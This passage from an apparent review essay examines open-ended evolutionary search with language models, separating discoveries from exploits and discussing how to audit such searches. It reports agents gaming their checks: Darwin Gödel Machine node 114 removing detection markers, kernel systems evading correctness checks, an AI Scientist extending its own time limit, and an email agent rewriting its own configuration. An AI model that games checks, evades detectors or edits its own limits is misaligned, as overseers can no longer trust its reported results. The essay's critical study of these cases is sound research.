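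A plausible explanation is that some designs remove an obstacle that any model would face, while others make up for one model's weakness. An agent that must overwrite a whole file to change one line will struggle in a large project however good its model is, which would explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 19.0% in the starting agent. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing a single file from scratch, so this limitation matters less, and a stronger model can do without much of the help that o3-mini needed.

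Hu and colleagues saw something similar in their logic puzzles. The design that worked best with GPT-3.5 had an elaborate feedback mechanism, while stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 needed the elaborate mechanism because it was poor at evaluating its own answers. If so, an archive of agent designs partly reflects the weaknesses of the model used in the search, and a design that scored lower with one model may be the better starting point for the next. This is another reason to keep low-scoring designs and to retest the archive whenever the model changes.

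## Behaviour that no one specified

During its run on SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained a more precise editing tool that its designers had not listed in advance. But a second model had suggested the tool and the benchmark rewarded it, so whether anyone specified it depends on what "specified" means. Researchers who report that a search produced something nobody specified may mean any of four things, each of which needs a different test.

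| Sense | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | No rule or line of the starting code states the behaviour | Read the rules and the code |
| Unrewarded | The scorer gives no credit for the behaviour or its effects | Score similar artefacts with and without it |
| Unpredicted | The designers did not expect it | Compare it with forecasts they wrote before the run |
| Unproposed | The foundation model would not suggest it if simply asked | Ask the model as often as the search did, without the archive |

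Most of the interesting behaviour in a simulation is not written into its rules. The rules of the Game of Life specify only when a cell lives or dies, yet they produce gliders, small shapes that crawl across the grid. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman and colleagues explain that programmers can be surprised by their own algorithms because, by a standard result in computer science, the only way to learn the outcome of many programs is to run them.

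Unrewarded behaviour is rarer than unspecified behaviour, because a score also favours whatever raises it indirectly. For example, a score for distance travelled rewards legs if they carry a creature further, even though its formula has no term for legs.

Whether a behaviour is unpredicted depends on whose predictions are considered. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. They also warn that hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an event was easy to foresee, can lead readers to dismiss a genuine surprise. Written forecasts would help if they distinguished between predicting a kind of behaviour and predicting a specific instance, since a designer may expect the search to exploit some loophole without knowing which.

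The last sense applies only to searches that use a foundation model. Such a model has learnt from a vast amount of code and research, so one good prompt might have produced the same answer as the search. In Bradley and colleagues' work, for example, evolving poems brought no clear gain over asking for varied ones.

All four senses differ from the "emergent abilities" of language models, which are skills that smaller models lack and larger models of the same kind have. Researchers find those abilities by giving the same test to models of several sizes, but they have to keep the model fixed and vary the search to find what the search contributes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's models stayed frozen throughout, so its improvement within a run was not an effect of scale.

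### Lenia patterns that move, meet and multiply

The clearest case of unrewarded behaviour comes from a search that used no foundation model. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) looked for versions of Lenia in which a compact pattern forms, moves and survives collisions. People had already found moving patterns in Lenia by hand, but these often broke up in collisions.

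The researchers divided the simulated world into two layers. One holds fixed obstacles that no matter can enter. The other holds the matter, and the search can change its starting pattern and the 132 numbers that control its rules. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern has reached.
2. It looks through its history for the rules whose pattern ended up closest to that target.
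3. It adjusts those rules by gradient descent, sometimes after a random mutation, so that the matter forms a disk at the target after 50 time steps. Obstacles lie scattered over half of the grid.
4. It tests the new rules on 20 obstacle layouts and stores them with the position they reached.

Rules that move a pattern a short way thus become stepping stones to rules that move it further and eventually past obstacles.

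Ten such searches saved 1,600 sets of rules, of which 486 produced moving agents. Of these agents, 261 were robust, meaning they survived more than 95% of the obstacle tests. Random search ran the same number of simulations, about 117,000, and found 30 moving agents, 20 of them robust. These counts are comparable, but the success rates aren't, because the diversity search saved only the end point of each optimisation. Many of the 486 agents descend from one another, so there were fewer than 486 separate discoveries. One of the ten searches found no robust agents.

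No one programmed these behaviours directly, but the score rewarded movement and survival, and the researchers were looking for both. Hamon and colleagues got more surprising results when they put several copies of an agent in one grid, because each agent had developed alone. Some agents kept their own shape when they met instead of merging. Others drew together and travelled as a pair, separating briefly at an obstacle and then rejoining. In some collisions, two agents produced a third.

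The researchers suggest explanations for two of these behaviours. The score penalised matter that spread too far, so the rules may suppress any growth that would make an agent too big, including growth through contact with a neighbour. Reproduction seems to occur when one agent has just hit a wall and is growing to repair itself. Extra matter from the other agent can then split off and develop into a complete individual. If these explanations are right, both behaviours are by-products of abilities that the score rewarded. The score did not reward the behaviours themselves, since no simulation in the search contained two agents. Hamon and colleagues describe them from observation and do not report how many of the 486 agents show them.

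The Lenia forms that ASAL found by searching for images far apart in CLIP's embedding space are harder to classify. The search favours unusual forms in general, but it does not favour a pattern that looks like a bacterium over an equally unusual one that looks like something else. Kumar and colleagues found the variety they wanted, but they did not say beforehand which forms they expected, so their reports of surprise are weak evidence of whether the forms were predictable.

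### Jumping robots and agents that check their work

The search had scored only rewards for walking forward, so the hyperagents' jumping robots seem to be a discovery. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues can't have found the jumping very surprising, because they name it as the better way to raise the robot's body when they describe the final test.

It is also unclear whether the model could have proposed jumping straight away. The starting agent is close to a test of this, because it passed the task to the model in a single call and returned the answer. It scored far lower than the evolved agents, but many of its reward functions failed to run because they used variables that the simulator did not have. The evolved agents had built up notes on which variables were valid and how to scale rewards. A model given those notes might have suggested jumping at once, so the low score does not establish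 that the model lacked the idea.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents acquired "peer-review mechanisms", but a model had proposed every individual change. The review steps may only recombine known practice, since programmers already reviewed one another's code and earlier hand-designed agents already criticised and revised their own answers.

The search could still have contributed the combination, the order of the changes or the choice between versions. For example, it tried more than one way of making small edits to a file. One version supported edits by line number or by text fragment and refused changes that altered too much of the file. A later, simpler version replaced a passage only if it occurred exactly once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that such differences in implementation can greatly affect performance, and that many later agents descended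 from the one with the simpler tool. A model asked for a good editing tool would probably suggest both ideas, but they have to be run to find out which works better.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more unexpected improvement in a system called AIDE². In this system, one agent repeatedly edits the code of another, which works on machine-learning and programming problems. The system keeps an edit only if the new agent scores higher than all previous ones. In an eight-day run, it kept seven of 99 proposed edits.

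The researchers then tested the agents on writing fast programs for graphics chips, a kind of task that had not counted toward the grade. The agents could measure each program's speed in isolation. The researchers put the programs inside larger training jobs and counted how often the apparent gain came from reward hacking. The starting agent reward-hacked in 55% of 38 cases, an agent from the middle of the run in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. The rate was also 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

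The grade never measured reward hacking, and Srikanth and colleagues had thought it plausible that selection would make it worse. But the grade came from hidden data, so agents scored higher when their results held up beyond the measurements they could see, which is close to rewarding honest work. The final agent's instructions include a reminder that hidden data determine the score and that robust solutions are better. The grade therefore partly rewarded the decline in reward hacking. The decline also amounts to only about nine cases out of 38 in one lineage, and the researchers could not tell which edits caused it.

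### When the score rises and the purpose fails

A search can produce discoveries, which are worth having for their own sake, and exploits, which raise the score but defeat its purpose. It keeps both for the same reason, so nothing in the search itself distinguishes them. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved optical system that met every formal requirement and beat two established families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

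Their collection contains 32 such stories in four groups. In one group, the score failed to capture what the researcher wanted. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for average speed over ten seconds, hoping for new ways of walking, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. In another group, the search found a bug, such as when robots in a video game learnt to walk up walls they were supposed to walk around. The other two groups are closer to discoveries. One contains solutions better than the researchers had thought possible, and the other solutions that resemble those found in nature.

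Charles Ofria's attempt to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster is particularly relevant to testing evolved agents. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves in the test environment. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them passed. The programs were too simple to have any notion of a test. This behaviour evolved because the system deleted only the faster programs whose speed showed up in the test.

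### An agent that hallucinated its goal

*Motif* (2023) was an early attempt to use a language model's judgement as a reward. Unlike most reports of exploits, it includes a comparison showing when the exploit does not appear. Its agents learn to play NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that displays short messages about what has just happened. Llama 2, an open language model, compared pairs of these messages and gave a preference for each pair. A smaller network learnt to predict these preferences, and its output became a reward for the agent.

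Agents trained only on the model's preferences earned a higher game score than agents trained to maximise that score. They also lived longer and were less likely to kill their pet. Their training did not reward the score directly, although the model's prompt did mention maximising it.

The researchers then added a second reward for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, the agent had a success rate of about 30% on a task where earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learnt to make its character hallucinate, so that a nearby monster would sometimes look like the oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the oracle.

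The exploit therefore satisfied the task's check but not the reward derived from the model. Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find it because they lacked the skills to survive for the thousands of turns it requires, so their failure to find it doesn't show that the task reward was sound. Agents learned those skills from the model-derived reward. The paper calls this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards which cause no trouble separately can produce unintended behaviour together.

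When the researchers reworded the language model's prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The faulty check was the same under both prompts, so a small difference in the model's preferences had determined whether the agent exploited it. Nobody could have predicted that from reading the prompts. With the original prompt and a corrected check, the agent also learnt the real task, though it succeeded less often.

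### A perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a similar failure when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have run a tool and reported its results when it had run nothing. The researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve agents that did not do this.

Each agent attempted three coding tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for keeping invented tool use out of its logs. It could earn another point for using tools in all of its calls to the model, but only if its logs contained no invented tool use. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2. To detect invented tool use, the program attached special markers to real tool calls and searched the model's own text for copies of those markers.

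After 150 iterations, two agents stood out. Node 96 scored 1.67 out of 2, the average for two perfect tasks and one with a single point. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried various ways to prevent invented results, such as deleting a reported result when no tool had run. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction not to change them, so the model could still invent results without being detected.

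This is objective hacking, but it does not show that the agent intended to cheat. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents during self-modification. The change to node 114 replaced the markers with a tidier format, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. The agent may have guessed what the markers were for, or made a careless change that happened to disable the detector. Either way, the search would have given the agent the highest score and favoured it as a parent.

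Zhang, Hu and colleagues also report that objective hacking was more frequent when agents could see the detection code, which suggests that some agents used their knowledge of the check. The paper gives no counts for either condition, so the size of the effect is unknown. Hiding the code does not prevent the problem, as node 114 shows.

Even the honest agent's record is open to interpretation. Deleting an invented result from the output removes a symptom, but the model may still tend to invent results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count the deletion as a partial solution because the agent no longer acts on a false report. That seems reasonable, though a stricter reader might classify some of node 96's repairs differently.

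### Loopholes in systems built to discover things

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Outside analysts could not reproduce the gains, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found a flaw in the evaluation code that had let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases. Sakana AI acknowledged this.

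The company had reported milder behaviour from its AI Scientist, which runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes tried to extend its own time limit instead of making the code faster.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models, found ways to exploit its evaluation as well as real mathematical results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls this a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, but a program can check only a finite number of points. The search sometimes found candidates that passed the check without meeting the condition. In other cases it exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the evaluation. Those models were helping to verify solutions, but a model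 that judges interestingness could be exploited in the same way.

The table sorts the main cases. A dash means the search used no foundation model that could make proposals. The predictions column is based on what researchers wrote afterwards.

| Behaviour | Unwritten | Unrewarded | Unpredicted | Unproposed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenia agents that move and survive (Hamon and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | – | Discovery |
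| Lenia agents that pair up or reproduce (Hamon and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | – | Discovery |
| Cell-like Lenia forms (ASAL) | Yes | Partly | Unclear | – | Discovery |
| Rewards that make a robot jump (Hyperagents) | Yes | Yes, during the search | No | Untested | Discovery |
| Review steps (Darwin Gödel Machine) | Yes | No | Unclear | No, for single steps | Discovery |
| Less reward hacking (AIDE²) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Untested | Discovery |
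| Creatures that fall over (Sims) | Yes | No | Yes | – | Exploit |
| The hallucinated oracle (*Motif*) | Yes | No | Yes | Untested | Exploit |
| Missing markers (node 114) | Yes | No | Partly | Untested | Exploit |
| Skipped correctness checks (AI CUDA Engineer) | Yes | No | Yes | Untested | Exploit |
| Gaps in the verifier (AlphaEvolve) | Yes | No | Unclear | Untested | Exploit |

Every exploit is marked "No" in the column for unrewarded behaviour, because an exploit by definition earns a high score. If "unspecified" means that neither the rules, the scorer nor the designers' stated intentions called for a behaviour, exploits are only partly unspecified, since the scorer favoured them. The pairing and reproduction seen in Lenia agents come closest to being fully unspecified.

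No case has been shown to be something the model wouldn't produce if asked directly. For most cases, nobody seems to have checked, although checking would take little compute compared with the search itself. Claims that language-model search produces ideas the model couldn't have proposed on its own therefore rest mainly on the finished systems performing better, which could also result from testing many ordinary ideas and keeping the good ones.

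### Whether open-endedness is to blame

Ecoffet and colleagues expected open-ended search to be especially prone to exploits because its scores are often guesses about what will eventually be useful. The cases above are weak evidence for this because Sims and most of the other researchers who reported misspecified scores were pursuing a fixed objective, as were the agents in *Motif*. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search for honest tool use also had a fixed objective, a numerical target with a known maximum.

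Goal-directed agents also surprise their makers without evolutionary search. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described reward hacking by leading models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes many cases from this year that look deliberate and planned.

Kernel writing allows a closer comparison, because several groups have trained models for it by ordinary reinforcement learning. *Kevin* (2025) reports that a small model often submitted a disguised copy of the reference program. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six variants of this trick from a much stronger model, such as kernels that run but don't affect the result. Neither project kept an archive or rewarded novelty. The AI CUDA Engineer's evolutionary search may have made its problem worse, but models clearly find exploits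 in this task without such a search.

Other causes have better support, such as a task that is too hard. According to *Kevin*, a model that can't write a correct kernel earns a reward only when it cheats, so training reinforces the cheating. A stronger model cheated less often but still left the difficult part of some tasks to the standard code. Another cause is an unclear task. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems for measuring reward hacking, found much higher rates of it on ambiguously worded problems. There were only nine of these, though, and in some the expected answer was so arbitrary that an honest solver had little chance of passing.

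Reinforcement learning after pretraining can also make exploits more common. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which it raised a model's rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the search. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. They compared three search strategies: branching from the best program so far, repeatedly revising the latest program, and revising in sequence but retaining the best.

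The three strategies did not rank consistently across coding agents. With Claude Code, all three had gaps between 43 and 48 percentage points. With OpenAI's Codex, branching gave the best hidden score, but with the open-source agent OpenCode it gave the largest gap. The model's strength mattered more than the strategy, and stronger models had smaller gaps. None of the strategies rewarded novelty, so the experiment shows that branching alone doesn't reliably increase exploits. It didn't test what an archive of diverse programs would do.

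Keeping an archive and rewarding novelty could plausibly make exploits either more or less of a problem. An archive can pass an exploit on to many descendants, and a reward for novelty may favour the strange states in which simulators break. But an archive also preserves legitimate work that a search for the highest score would abandon. In one *SpecBench* run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead selected a later program that only stored the answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The real compiler resembles node 96, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept in its archive despite its lower score.

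Settling the matter would take a control run. The same model would attempt the same tasks with the same checks and number of evaluations, once with an archive and novelty, once with a plain search for the highest score, and once with repeated sampling and no search. Researchers would then count the exploits that each run produced and, separately, those it selected as its best result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues already had reduced versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive or self-improvement, but for the experiment that produced node 114 they report only one run and no control.

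Counting the two separately matters because longer searches are more likely to find rare candidates. Suppose one candidate in 100 is an exploit that earns a perfect score. A search that tests ten independent candidates has about a 10% chance of finding one. A search that tests 150, as in the run that produced node 114, has a 78% chance, and if it finds one, the exploit will probably rank as its best result. A more open-ended search could therefore appear to cause exploits only because it ran for longer.

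### Stories without base rates

Collections of anecdotes can't show how common such behaviour is. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows how many uneventful runs those researchers also had. The request attracted memorable cases, which makes exploits look more frequent than they are. But researchers usually treat an exploit as a bug, fix it and publish only the corrected experiment, so many cases go unreported. The collection gives no way to tell which bias is larger.

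The collection's first-hand accounts, from more than 50 researchers, establish that such behaviour occurs in many kinds of system. One clear case is enough to show that a perfect score can be worthless. But selected examples are not enough to support Lehman and colleagues' suggestion that surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems.

Researchers have now measured how often coding agents hack their rewards. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly tried to improve a program. In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the optimisations on a set of algorithm problems, the visible score improved without a gain on the real tasks. The rate rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. In *SpecBench*, longer searches also didn't close the gap between visible scores and real performance, and sometimes widened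 it.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs that produced their gaps and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had written features that worked separately but failed when combined. In one database, each type of query passed its own test, but queries that combined them broke because the parts did not share information. A person who ran out of time could make the same mistake. This program and the one with the stored answers produce the same kind of gap, although only the second avoided doing the task.

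A definition that required evidence of intent would instead be too narrow. It would exclude Ofria's programs and perhaps node 114, where selection could have produced the exploit without any plan. It is more informative to report how often a score rises without a real gain and, separately, how many of those cases avoided the task altogether.

Discoveries also need base rates, but reports rarely give them. Hamon and colleagues are an exception because they compare their results with random search, though only for the moving agents, not the ones that reproduce. For ASAL's cell-like forms, it would help to know what share of the 8,192 saved simulations independent viewers found worth examining further, compared with the share in a random sample of the same size.

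## Steering and auditing an open-ended search

Without base rates, nobody can say how often an open-ended search will produce something its designers would reject. The designers still have to decide how to guide the search and which of its products to trust. Ecoffet and colleagues argue in general terms that this may be harder than in ordinary optimisation.

### Three levels of objective

The argument separates three things that could each count as the "objective" of a search:

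- The ideal objective is what the designer really wants. It includes wishes that usually go unsaid, such as causing no harm.
- The explicit incentives are the pressures that the program applies, such as a score, a novelty bonus or a rule for choosing parents.
- The agent incentives are the goals that the resulting agents pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the gaps with biological evolution, treating it as if its ideal objective were to create beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with intelligence. Humans don't directly pursue survival and reproduction, but have desires that served those ends in the past, such as hunger and sexual desire. Where food is plentiful, hunger can lead to obesity, and contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children.

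The argument then runs as follows:

1. A designer can program explicit incentives, but not the ideal objective itself.
2. In open-ended search, the incentives are often a guess about what will eventually lead to good results, so they can stray further from the ideal objective than an ordinary score would.
3. Agents that learn acquire goals that worked under the incentives they evolved with, and these goals may make no sense in new surroundings.
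4. The designer sets only the incentives and the starting conditions, and so influences the products indirectly, much as a regulator influences an economy.
5. Safety may therefore be harder to achieve in open-ended search than in a search for one specified thing.

The cases of objective hacking strongly support the claim that programmed incentives miss part of what designers want, but they provide little support for the contrast between open-ended search and ordinary optimisation.

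Existing systems provide the least evidence for the claim about agents' goals. Some systems evolve pictures, which have no goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves its foundation model unchanged, so any goals the model has come from its original training. The concern applies more directly to systems that train the agents themselves, such as POET and OMNI-EPIC.

The comparison with a regulator is too pessimistic for searches that run on a computer. Unlike a regulator, the designer of a search can pause it, examine every product and restart from an earlier point, provided that someone can recognise a bad one on inspection.

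Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that a gap between incentives and goals can be good. Humans have questioned their inherited drives and come to value justice, art and friendship, which a society devoted to maximising reproduction would have discarded as inefficient. Safety research usually tries to close such gaps, which may conflict with allowing beneficial ones. But people judge these departures from evolution's incentives by human standards, which the same process produced. An artificial agent that abandoned its incentives might adopt goals that suit nobody. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the outlook would be better if objective moral truths exist and any rational agent could discover them, which philosophers dispute.

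### Seven challenges and some replies

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend this argument to systems built on language models and list seven challenges.

| Challenge | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Unpredictability | A system that keeps producing novelty keeps moving away from what observers have seen |
| Creativity against control | Guidance that suited early artefacts may not suit later ones |
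| Misalignment | No one states the system's values as an objective, and they can drift as it changes |
| Traceability | Small early differences grow, so results are hard to reproduce or explain |
| Wasted resources | Useful results may come late or never; one search for a bin-packing method took about a million iterations |
| Social harm | Discoveries may outpace people's ability to absorb them, and responsibility for them is unclear |
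| Trade-offs | Speed, novelty and safety compete with one another |

A system that meets the novelty condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness will keep producing surprises, but its harms are not necessarily as hard to predict. For example, it was predictable that Picbreeder would produce only small pictures, even though nobody could have foreseen that one of them would be the Skull. Because the definition also requires learnability, continuous monitoring should work better than a single forecast at the start.

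Sheth and colleagues also try to define when a safety judgement expires. The estimated risk of a future artefact A is its expected harm h, given what the observer knows at time t:

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | knowledge at time t]

An artefact is acceptable if this risk is no greater than a limit ε. Certification fails if one artefact is within the limit and a later one exceeds it. Both risk estimates in the formula use the knowledge available at time t, so the formula describes a danger that the observer already expects. It doesn't cover artefacts with low estimated risk and high actual harm, which would be more worrying and are the cases that the surrounding argument is about.

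Two recent examples involve OpenClaw, an agent program that can work on a person's real email. One agent began deleting messages after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. Another reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. These cases show that a long-running agent can drift away from its instructions, but they are weaker evidence about open-ended search because neither agent was part of a search with an archive or a reward for novelty.

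Sheth and colleagues also overstate the trade-off between speed, novelty and safety when they write that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third". This could hold for a system that already uses its resources as well as possible, but a badly run search could improve all three, for example by adding a quick check that rejects broken programs before they waste computing time or do damage.

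One reply from people who build open-ended systems is that they can contain the search. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolve programs that attack one another in Core War, a programming game with its own artificial machine and language. The programs can't run anywhere else, so the researchers can study an arms race without releasing anything harmful. This protection depends on the domain, and the same paper suggests using the method to find real security exploits, which would work outside the game.

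Another reply is that open-ended search can itself improve safety. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses it to look for a model's unexpected failures before people rely on the model. Clune also co-wrote the argument about the three levels of objective, so one researcher can hold both views. Sheth and colleagues accept that this use is an important benefit, but answer that the same methods can also produce failures in conditions nobody has tested.

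Groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control, but in one simulation their cooperation depended on conditions that the designers had set. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language-model agents gather food, produce offspring and leave written notes for one another. Altruism was common and aggression was rare, which the paper attributes partly to the cooperative habits that models learn in training. When agents could not see existing notes, altruism fell and individual aggression reached its highest level. Plentiful food also brought more aggression between groups. These results support Sheth and colleagues' warning against relying on such cooperation elsewhere.

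### What biology suggests about steering

How much a designer can control a search depends partly on whether it would produce similar results if run again. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the "tape of life" were replayed, human-level intelligence would probably not reappear. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the evidence on his claim as mixed. It includes the separate evolution of Australia's animals, similar traits in unrelated species, and laboratory experiments.

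Attempts to steer biological evolution have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and a Russian experiment produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. Other interventions went badly wrong. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without solving the problem they were brought in to solve.

Ecoffet and colleagues mainly draw a lesson of humility from these cases, but the cases also differ in how much control people kept over the animals. The fox breeders tested each generation for tameness, chose the parents and kept the animals in enclosures. Nobody chose which toads would breed after their release. A search over programs in a sandbox is closer to the fox experiment if its designers can test directly for the trait they want. Once the search's products copy themselves or act outside the sandbox, it is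 closer to the release of the toads.

Designers could also try to keep a search away from certain regions. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a benchmark based on the Innovation Engine, which evolved pictures for 1,000 categories. The search would have to find good pictures for a list of desirable categories without ever finding a good one for a forbidden category. The hard part is avoiding a bad artefact without evaluating it. This matters in robotics because testing a bad controller may break the robot, whereas scoring a bad picture does no harm.

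Sheth and colleagues propose related limits, such as staying close to behaviour already known to be safe or capping how much an artefact may change in one step. A rule that excludes unfamiliar artefacts may also exclude stepping stones. That drawback is acceptable when a single bad evaluation could cause serious damage, but in a search for pictures the limits would mostly make the archive less interesting.

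### Independent runs of Core War

Kumar and colleagues tested predictability more directly by running the same kind of search 96 times in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash and being the last one running. Warriors can overwrite any cell, including their own code, so a small change in the code can reverse the outcome of a battle.

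Each run started from a different human-written warrior. In every round, GPT-4.1 mini rewrote warriors, and MAP-Elites grouped them by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, then kept the best in each group. The round's winner joined the opponents that the next round's warriors had to beat. The paper takes its name from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their competitors.

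The researchers measured each winner's behaviour as a list of its scores against 317 human-written warriors, and its code as a text embedding. Over the rounds, warriors beat or tied with a larger share of these opponents. Behaviour also became more alike across independent runs, but code did not. The runs seemed to approach similar behaviour through different programs, as unrelated animals have evolved similar eyes.

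The convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by pooling many runs. They estimated that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Part of the convergence may also come from the measure of behaviour. If every warrior beat every human opponent, the warriors' lists of scores would be nearly identical even if they fought in quite different ways. All the runs used the same language model, so the result doesn't show that searches with different models would converge.

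A designer could therefore roughly predict that later warriors will be good all-rounders, but not what a particular run would produce. An auditor who read the code from one run would also learn little about the code from another. Tests of behaviour carry over between runs better than code reviews do, though they detect only the behaviour they were built to measure.

### Auditing the scorer

When designers can't predict a search's behaviour well, they have to check what it does. They can audit the scorer, the search process and its products. It makes sense to start with the scorer because its errors influence everything that enters the archive.

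The most direct check on a model judge is to compare its choices with people's, as the study of theorems and the rerun of Picbreeder did. Models that judged human-written mathematics problems well had trouble with problems written by models, so the comparison should use artefacts from the search itself. It should include the highest-scoring artefacts, since their scores are the most likely to come from exploiting the scorer, as Bradley and colleagues suspected of their top-scoring texts. Human raters should not see the model's scores.

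People can check only a small part of a large archive. A second model, preferably one quite unlike the scorer, can assess the rest and flag the artefacts on which the two models' judgements differ, so that people can check those.

Repeated captioning, which Earle and colleagues proposed for the grey patterns in their Picbreeder archives, tests whether the scorer interprets an artefact consistently. A similar check would need no extra model calls in *TerraLingua*, where a model scored the novelty of each note five times and the researchers used the average. Averaging reduces random variation in the score but hides how much the five scores differed. A note with scores of 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5 has the same average as one that received 3 every time, but only the first needs a second look. Neither check can reveal a consistent error, such as a model mistaking a lump for a skull every time.

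### Auditing the process

A lineage record stores each artefact's parent and the change that produced the artefact. An archive that saves every parent makes part of the tracing easy, although Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are hard to trace. For example, an auditor could quickly trace the perfect score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114 to the missing markers, because there are only two modifications to check.

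A record of what changed doesn't always show why a behaviour appeared. Srikanth and colleagues had all the accepted edits to AIDE² but could not tell which had reduced reward hacking. Some changes may matter only in combination, and others may have survived by luck.

Lineages are less reliable when a model has to infer them. In *TerraLingua*, the agents' notes have no recorded parents, so a language model reads what the agent writing each note could see and remember, then names the earlier notes that probably influenced it. The model also gives each link a confidence score, and the researchers measured lineages using only links that scored at least 0.7. In the main condition, the longest chains averaged 175 notes.

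The condition in which agents could not see any existing notes gives a rough check on these links. The longest inferred chains there still averaged 51. Some of those links may be real, because agents could remember their own notes and hear about others in messages, but a note that nobody could read should have had much less influence. The gap between 175 and 51 suggests that the method detects some real links, but the average of 51 is a reason to doubt the exact length of any chain. Comparing the model's links with the true parents in a system that records them would measure its errors properly.

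Ecoffet and colleagues propose finding causes with forked reruns, in which the researcher saves the state of a search and restarts several copies from it with different random seeds. Suppose an exploit appears by step 100 in one of ten copies restarted from step 40 and in nine of ten restarted from step 60. Something between steps 40 and 60 probably made the exploit likely, and the lineage record shows which changes to examine. If the exploit instead appears in about half the copies from either point, it has an earlier cause or depends mostly on chance.

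Forking is expensive for searches over agents. At the original run's price, rerunning the second half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run ten times would cost roughly $110,000. Even if none of the ten reruns showed a particular behaviour, it could still appear in up to about 26% of reruns, at 95% confidence. Repeating a whole search, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues did on Polyglot, tests whether the final score is stable but not when a particular trait became likely. Reruns also need the original foundation model, which its developer may withdraw.

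Researchers can use ablations, such as those on the Darwin Gödel Machine, to test which part of a method matters, and forks to test which event in a single run mattered. They can also test new artefacts against old ones. In Core War, warriors can form cycles in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A search that tests each new warrior against only the previous winner may therefore find a new winner in every round while repeating the same cycle. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer such cycles when warriors competed against as many as ten earlier winners instead of one.

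### Auditing the products

The most familiar way to check what a search produces is to test it on tasks that played no part in the search. In Core War, before their multi-round experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved specialists, each against one of 294 human-written warriors. As a group, the specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of those opponents, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%. Judging each specialist only by its result against its own target would greatly overestimate how well it could fight.

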